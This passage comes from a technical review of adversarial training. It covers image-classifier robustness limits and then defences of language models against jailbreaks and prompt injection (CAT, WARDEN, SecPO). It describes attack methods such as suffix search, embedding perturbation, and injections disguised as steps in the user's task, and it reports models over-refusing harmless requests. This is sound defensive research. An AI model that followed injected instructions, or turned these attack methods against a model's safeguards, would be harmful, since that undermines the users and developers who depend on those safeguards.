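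The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Matching human accuracy, also estimated at about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. These figures are uncertain because the record run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion. They also apply only to one family of networks and one version of TRADES. There is better support for the more modest conclusion that larger versions of current methods bring slow gains. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* studies the same question with its own scaling laws and notes that the best networks are often very large ones from industrial laboratories.

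### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A limit below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that some attacked images are impossible to classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions, rating their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

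On average, people did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, and they labelled about 64% of the attacked ones correctly. If they also labelled correctly all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one was right with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had changed the image to show a recognisable object of another class. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. The other invalid images did not clearly show any object. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

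The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau is less impressive than it looks, because one figure comes from a long extrapolation and the other from three project members looking at 32-by-32-pixel images. The attack also targeted the network, not these people, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness. And because the team looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, removing them could only raise the network's score. The examples are more convincing. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who fooled people with small changes to high-resolution ImageNet photographs, and did so more easily when they computed the changes on a robust network.

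The problem is that the perturbation set at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 contains changes that make the original label wrong for perhaps 7% of the test images. A classifier that labeled every picture as people do would have a high adversarial loss on those images, and to get a perfect score it would have to output "horse" where people see something else. Preliminary results from the same team indicate that attacks during training also produce invalid images, so the network learns from some wrong labels.

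The ball leaves out many changes that people handle easily, such as fog. On 1,000 images with the heaviest simulated fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training does improve accuracy when averaged over many kinds of corruption. Still, a small adversarial loss is evidence of robustness only to the changes in S, and at this ε a classifier should respond to some of those changes.

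### New layers, larger models and more thinking time

Work on min-max training without extra data continues. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) inserts a small module that rescales a network's internal activations. Adding it to PGD training of an 18-layer network raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 84.37%. The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack more than doubled, so much of the gain under PGD probably arises because the module makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. Pan's PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% on a network of similar size, though with different settings.

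Other methods add to a trained network instead of changing how it is trained. One entry on RobustBench mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, without further training. It reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% under AutoAttack. Compared with the 2023 record network, its clean accuracy is about two percentage points higher and its robust accuracy about one point lower.

On ImageNet, most recent work on scale no longer restricts attacks to the ε ball. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included geometric patterns laid over the picture, changes of artistic style, and blur or noise, with no limit on the size of the change and no access to the model. Attack success rates were 3.2 percentage points lower with ten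 times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. Larger models tended to have more data, so these two figures overlap. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, although other models had about 155 times as much training data.

These attacks do not search for the worst change to each image, so the results do not directly measure the adversarial loss. However, Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger ImageNet models are generally more robust under AutoAttack too.

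Another idea is to use more computation when the model answers. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, studied this in models that take both images and text. They discuss an earlier test of OpenAI's o1 model on altered images, in which the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the longest reasoning tested. They suspected that extra reasoning helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked image.

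To test this, they compared three related models with no, some and a lot of adversarial training. Each model had to describe a picture that contained a written insult, while PGD changed the pixels by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat the insult. They then added an instruction to ignore text in the picture. For the most heavily trained model, the instruction raised the attacker's loss from 12.4 to 21.1 after 300 steps, making the insult much less likely. The loss hardly changed for the model with some adversarial training, and the attack succeeded despite the instruction on the model with none. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

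Similarly, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little robustness from longer reasoning at first, but gained much more from it after McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images.

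## The same training scheme applied to language models (2024 to 2026)

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but rewording or extending a request can still produce a harmful answer. Researchers have adapted the 2017 objective to defend against these attacks, called jailbreaks.

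### Discrete inputs and an open-ended attacker

PGD changes each pixel by a small amount, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker has to search over whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a request. The attacker can use gradients to choose which substitutions to try, but still has to test them.

The perturbation set also has no agreed radius, because the number of words changed is a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed. Rewriting every word can preserve a meaning that a one-word edit would alter. Researchers therefore define the set by the kind of attack, for example all suffixes of a certain length, and robustness to one kind doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

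The defender's goal is different too. A model that refuses every request resists every jailbreak but is useless, like the small MNIST networks that ignored their input. The objective therefore needs a term that rewards useful answers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write it in this form, which they take from an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues:

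$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim \mathcal{D}_h}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*) + \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta\in S(x)} \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

The first average, the adversarial term, is over harmful requests x, each paired with a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ. Training makes the safe reply more likely and the harmful one less likely under attack. The second average, the utility term, is over ordinary requests with good answers and involves no attack.

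The attacker maximises only the probability of ŷ, which is one part of the learner's loss. As with BETA, the attacker and learner optimise different quantities, so Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to the update.

The loss also has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of ŷ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ lowers it by 23, although the model was already practically certain not to give that reply. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this adversarial term tended to dominate training, and that models stopped answering harmless requests when training lowered it too far. They therefore set cut-offs beyond which further reductions hardly count.

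### Running PGD on the vectors behind the tokens

A language model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, perturbs these vectors instead of the text. Before each update to the model, it runs ten PGD steps, which together can move each vector by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

This takes far less computation because one gradient shows how to change all the vectors at once. The method of Mazeika and colleagues, R2D2, searches over text and has to try 512 candidates at each of five steps. It needs 2,570 forward and backward passes for one attacked request, while CAT needs 20. Over the whole of training, R2D2 used 165.6 million passes and CAT 234,000, partly because CAT's run was shorter and its batches smaller. (The paper's headline factor of 299 is for a variant called CAPO, which replaces the utility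 data with a penalty for moving away from the original model.)

The ball of radius ε around a text's embeddings probably doesn't contain the embeddings of any other text. For Mistral-7B, ε was 5% of the average length of an embedding. If two unrelated tokens have embeddings of average length at right angles to each other, swapping one for the other moves the embedding by 1.41 times that length, or about 28 times ε. Robustness inside the ball therefore doesn't imply robustness to even one changed word, and only experiments can show whether it carries over to changes in the text.

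The table shows results for four models from 2023 and 2024. The first three columns give the share of 40 harmful requests on which a text attack succeeded, before and after CAT.

| Model | Suffix search | Genetic rewriting | Rewriting by another model | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
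| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

CAT used none of these attacks in training, so some robustness carried over from attacks on vectors to attacks on text. It carried over poorly to the third attack on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, but on a fifth model, Zephyr-7B, that attack's success rate fell from 87.5% to 10%. The attacks during training were essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with the CAPO loss but no attack, the success rate of suffix search fell by only 2.5 points, a difference of one request.

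Models can also learn to respond to a request's phrasing instead of its harmfulness. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused commands phrased bluntly, like the harmful requests in its training data, and complied with the same commands phrased politely, whether or not they were harmful. This resembles label leaking in FGSM training.

### Perturbing internal layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors that an internal layer computes for each token. It minimises the clean loss plus a multiple of the highest loss that such a perturbation can cause. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step PGD attack takes about two-thirds of the computation.

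To reduce the computation, they attack a smaller copy of the model, without the neurons that matter least to the loss, and apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. They also train only a small correction to one layer's vectors, which amounts to 0.0118% of the parameters. Together these changes cut the computation per step by 29.6% on average, but make the model moderately less robust. The correction has to cover a window of tokens at the end of the text. If it covers only the last token, attention, which mixes information from different positions, carries the perturbation in from earlier tokens. These results are for language models used as classifiers, so they don't show whether a model still writes useful replies.

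### A theory of why vector attacks help

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, use a simplified model to study how adversarial training on embedding vectors transfers to attacks on text. The model learns in context, meaning that it picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N examples of a linear regression problem and a new input whose value the model must predict. The model is a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, reduced to one linear attention layer, with a matrix W that turns each input into an embedding. During training the attacker moves the embeddings by up to ε, and in testing it changes some of the original inputs.

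They prove an upper bound on the test error under attack, and this bound falls as the training radius ε grows. The largest singular value of W, σ, is the most that W stretches any direction, so an input change of length r moves the embedding by at most σr. Training against all embedding changes of length up to ε therefore covers every input change of length up to ε/σ.

This explanation depends on inputs that can change by small amounts, which tokens can't. A falling upper bound also doesn't prove that the error itself falls, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that a larger radius made real models less useful. The bound is best when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT. They report a better balance of robustness and usefulness across six language models and six attacks.

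### WARDEN and the hardest examples

CAT gives every harmful request the same weight. WARDEN, a method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, adds a second adversary that reweights the requests to make the average loss as high as possible. The new weights must stay within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the equal ones. This problem has an almost closed-form solution, in which a request with adversarial loss ℓᵢ gets a weight proportional to

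$$\exp\!\big(\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)\big)$$

where κ is a fixed constant and λ a single number that training adjusts. Suppose three requests have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. With λ + κ = 10 the fourth gets 29% of the weight, and with λ + κ = 1 it gets 71%.

On Mistral-7B, WARDEN lowered the average success rate of four attacks on a CAPO-trained model from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model answered only 47.5% of harmless requests, down from 97.5%, so part of the gain came from refusing more requests overall.

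Smaller gains are hard to separate from chance. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 6.25% for a CAT model that Zhang and colleagues had retrained and 4.5% for one version of WARDEN. The CAT model that its developers released had a rate of 1.25% in the same tests, so retraining CAT changed the rate more than WARDEN did. With 40 test requests, each success adds 2.5 points on most of the attacks.

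### SecPO and prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. The attacker may write anything in that material but cannot change the user's request. In *SecPO* (October 2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues used attacks on actual text to train models to ignore the hidden instructions.

For each training example, one language model proposes injections, the model in training responds, and another language model scores how far the response follows the injection. After 240 attempts, the highest-scoring injection goes into the training batch, and the attacks for the next batch target the updated model. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 19,157 examples, the procedure took about 4.6 million attempts and 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

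They also changed the loss. The best earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another more strongly than a fixed reference model does. Let R(x) be the log-probability of the right reply to x minus that of the reply the attacker wants. With x′ the injected version of x, R₀ the value for the undefended model and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), the two losses are

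$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[R_\theta(x') - R_0(x')]\big), \qquad L_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[R_\theta(x') - R_0(x)]\big)$$

DPO compares the new model with an undefended model under attack, while SecPO compares it with an undefended model that sees no attack. Suppose the undefended model's R₀ is 50 without the injection and −50 with it, and β is 0.1, the value used in training. If training raises R_θ(x′) to zero, the two replies are equally likely, so the model is still far from safe. Yet the DPO loss is only 0.007, and SGD makes almost no further correction. The SecPO loss is 5.0, and its gradient is about 150 times as large.

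The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B. An adaptive attack counts as successful if any of its attempts works. The two searches had up to 800 attempts per example. The trained attacker had ten, and is a language model that learned through reinforcement learning to write injections.

| Training | Fixed injections | Genetic search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
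| Fixed injections, DPO | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Adversarial, DPO | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Adversarial, SecPO | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

All three models look equally secure when tested only with fixed injections. The average score on six tests of ordinary ability rose only slightly, from 46.9% for the undefended model to 47.5% with SecPO.

Chen and colleagues also tried continuous attacks, because they take less computation. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into each injection, in one of three positions, and optimised them for five or ten steps before each DPO update. None of the six configurations improved on training with fixed text. Fixed injections succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training with fixed text. In the worst case, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46.7% to 25.9%.

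The loss of ability is a drawback, but the security comparison is weak evidence against continuous attacks because it used only fixed injections, the one test in the table that does not distinguish between the models. The trials also differ from CAT, which moves the existing vectors within a small ball and includes a utility term.

### Which parts of the image result carry over

The min-max objective has the same form for language models, but a low value guarantees much less than it does for an image classifier. The loss concerns only one particular harmful reply, so a model that almost never gives that reply may still give the same content in other words.

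The importance of alternating between attack and update is less clear. Chen and colleagues reused the injections found against Llama-3.1-8B to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without any new attacks. Genetic search then succeeded on 13.3% of examples, compared with 93.7% after training on simple fixed injections. So strong attacks can help even when they are out of date, perhaps because the model saw each example only once and had little chance to memorise it. With the DPO loss, though, the success rate after training on reused injections was 60.9%, about twice the 29.2% for the smaller model trained on fresh attacks. Only a comparison on the same model could show how much of that difference comes from reusing old attacks.

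The loss also falls when language models are trained this way, and it is no easier to interpret than in image training. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with two ways of setting λ. The loss fell in both runs, with spikes, but the average attack success rate was 36.9% with one and 20.6% with the other. In SecPO's training, the attacker rarely found an effective injection after update 30 of about 75, yet searches with more attempts still succeeded on about 12% of examples at the end of training. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under suffix search, which would make the loss under continuous attacks a good predictor of the other. But their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with only four data points.

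Robustness to attacks not used in training carries over best, but unevenly. Two of the three adaptive attacks on the SecPO models resemble the training attack in using a language model to refine injections. The third, a trained attacker, works differently and did no better, though it had far fewer attempts. The defended Qwen model was trained only on text injections, but it also resisted instructions written into images. These attacks never succeeded in three tests where they had worked on the undefended model 80% to 100% of the time. But when Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on embedding changes, the attack broke every model they had trained.

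The attacks that still work against SecPO tend to present the attacker's instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. In one set of simulated office, coding and browsing tasks, 140 of 1,838 attacks succeeded. In 75 of those, the model also completed the user's task, so a utility score would count them as successes.
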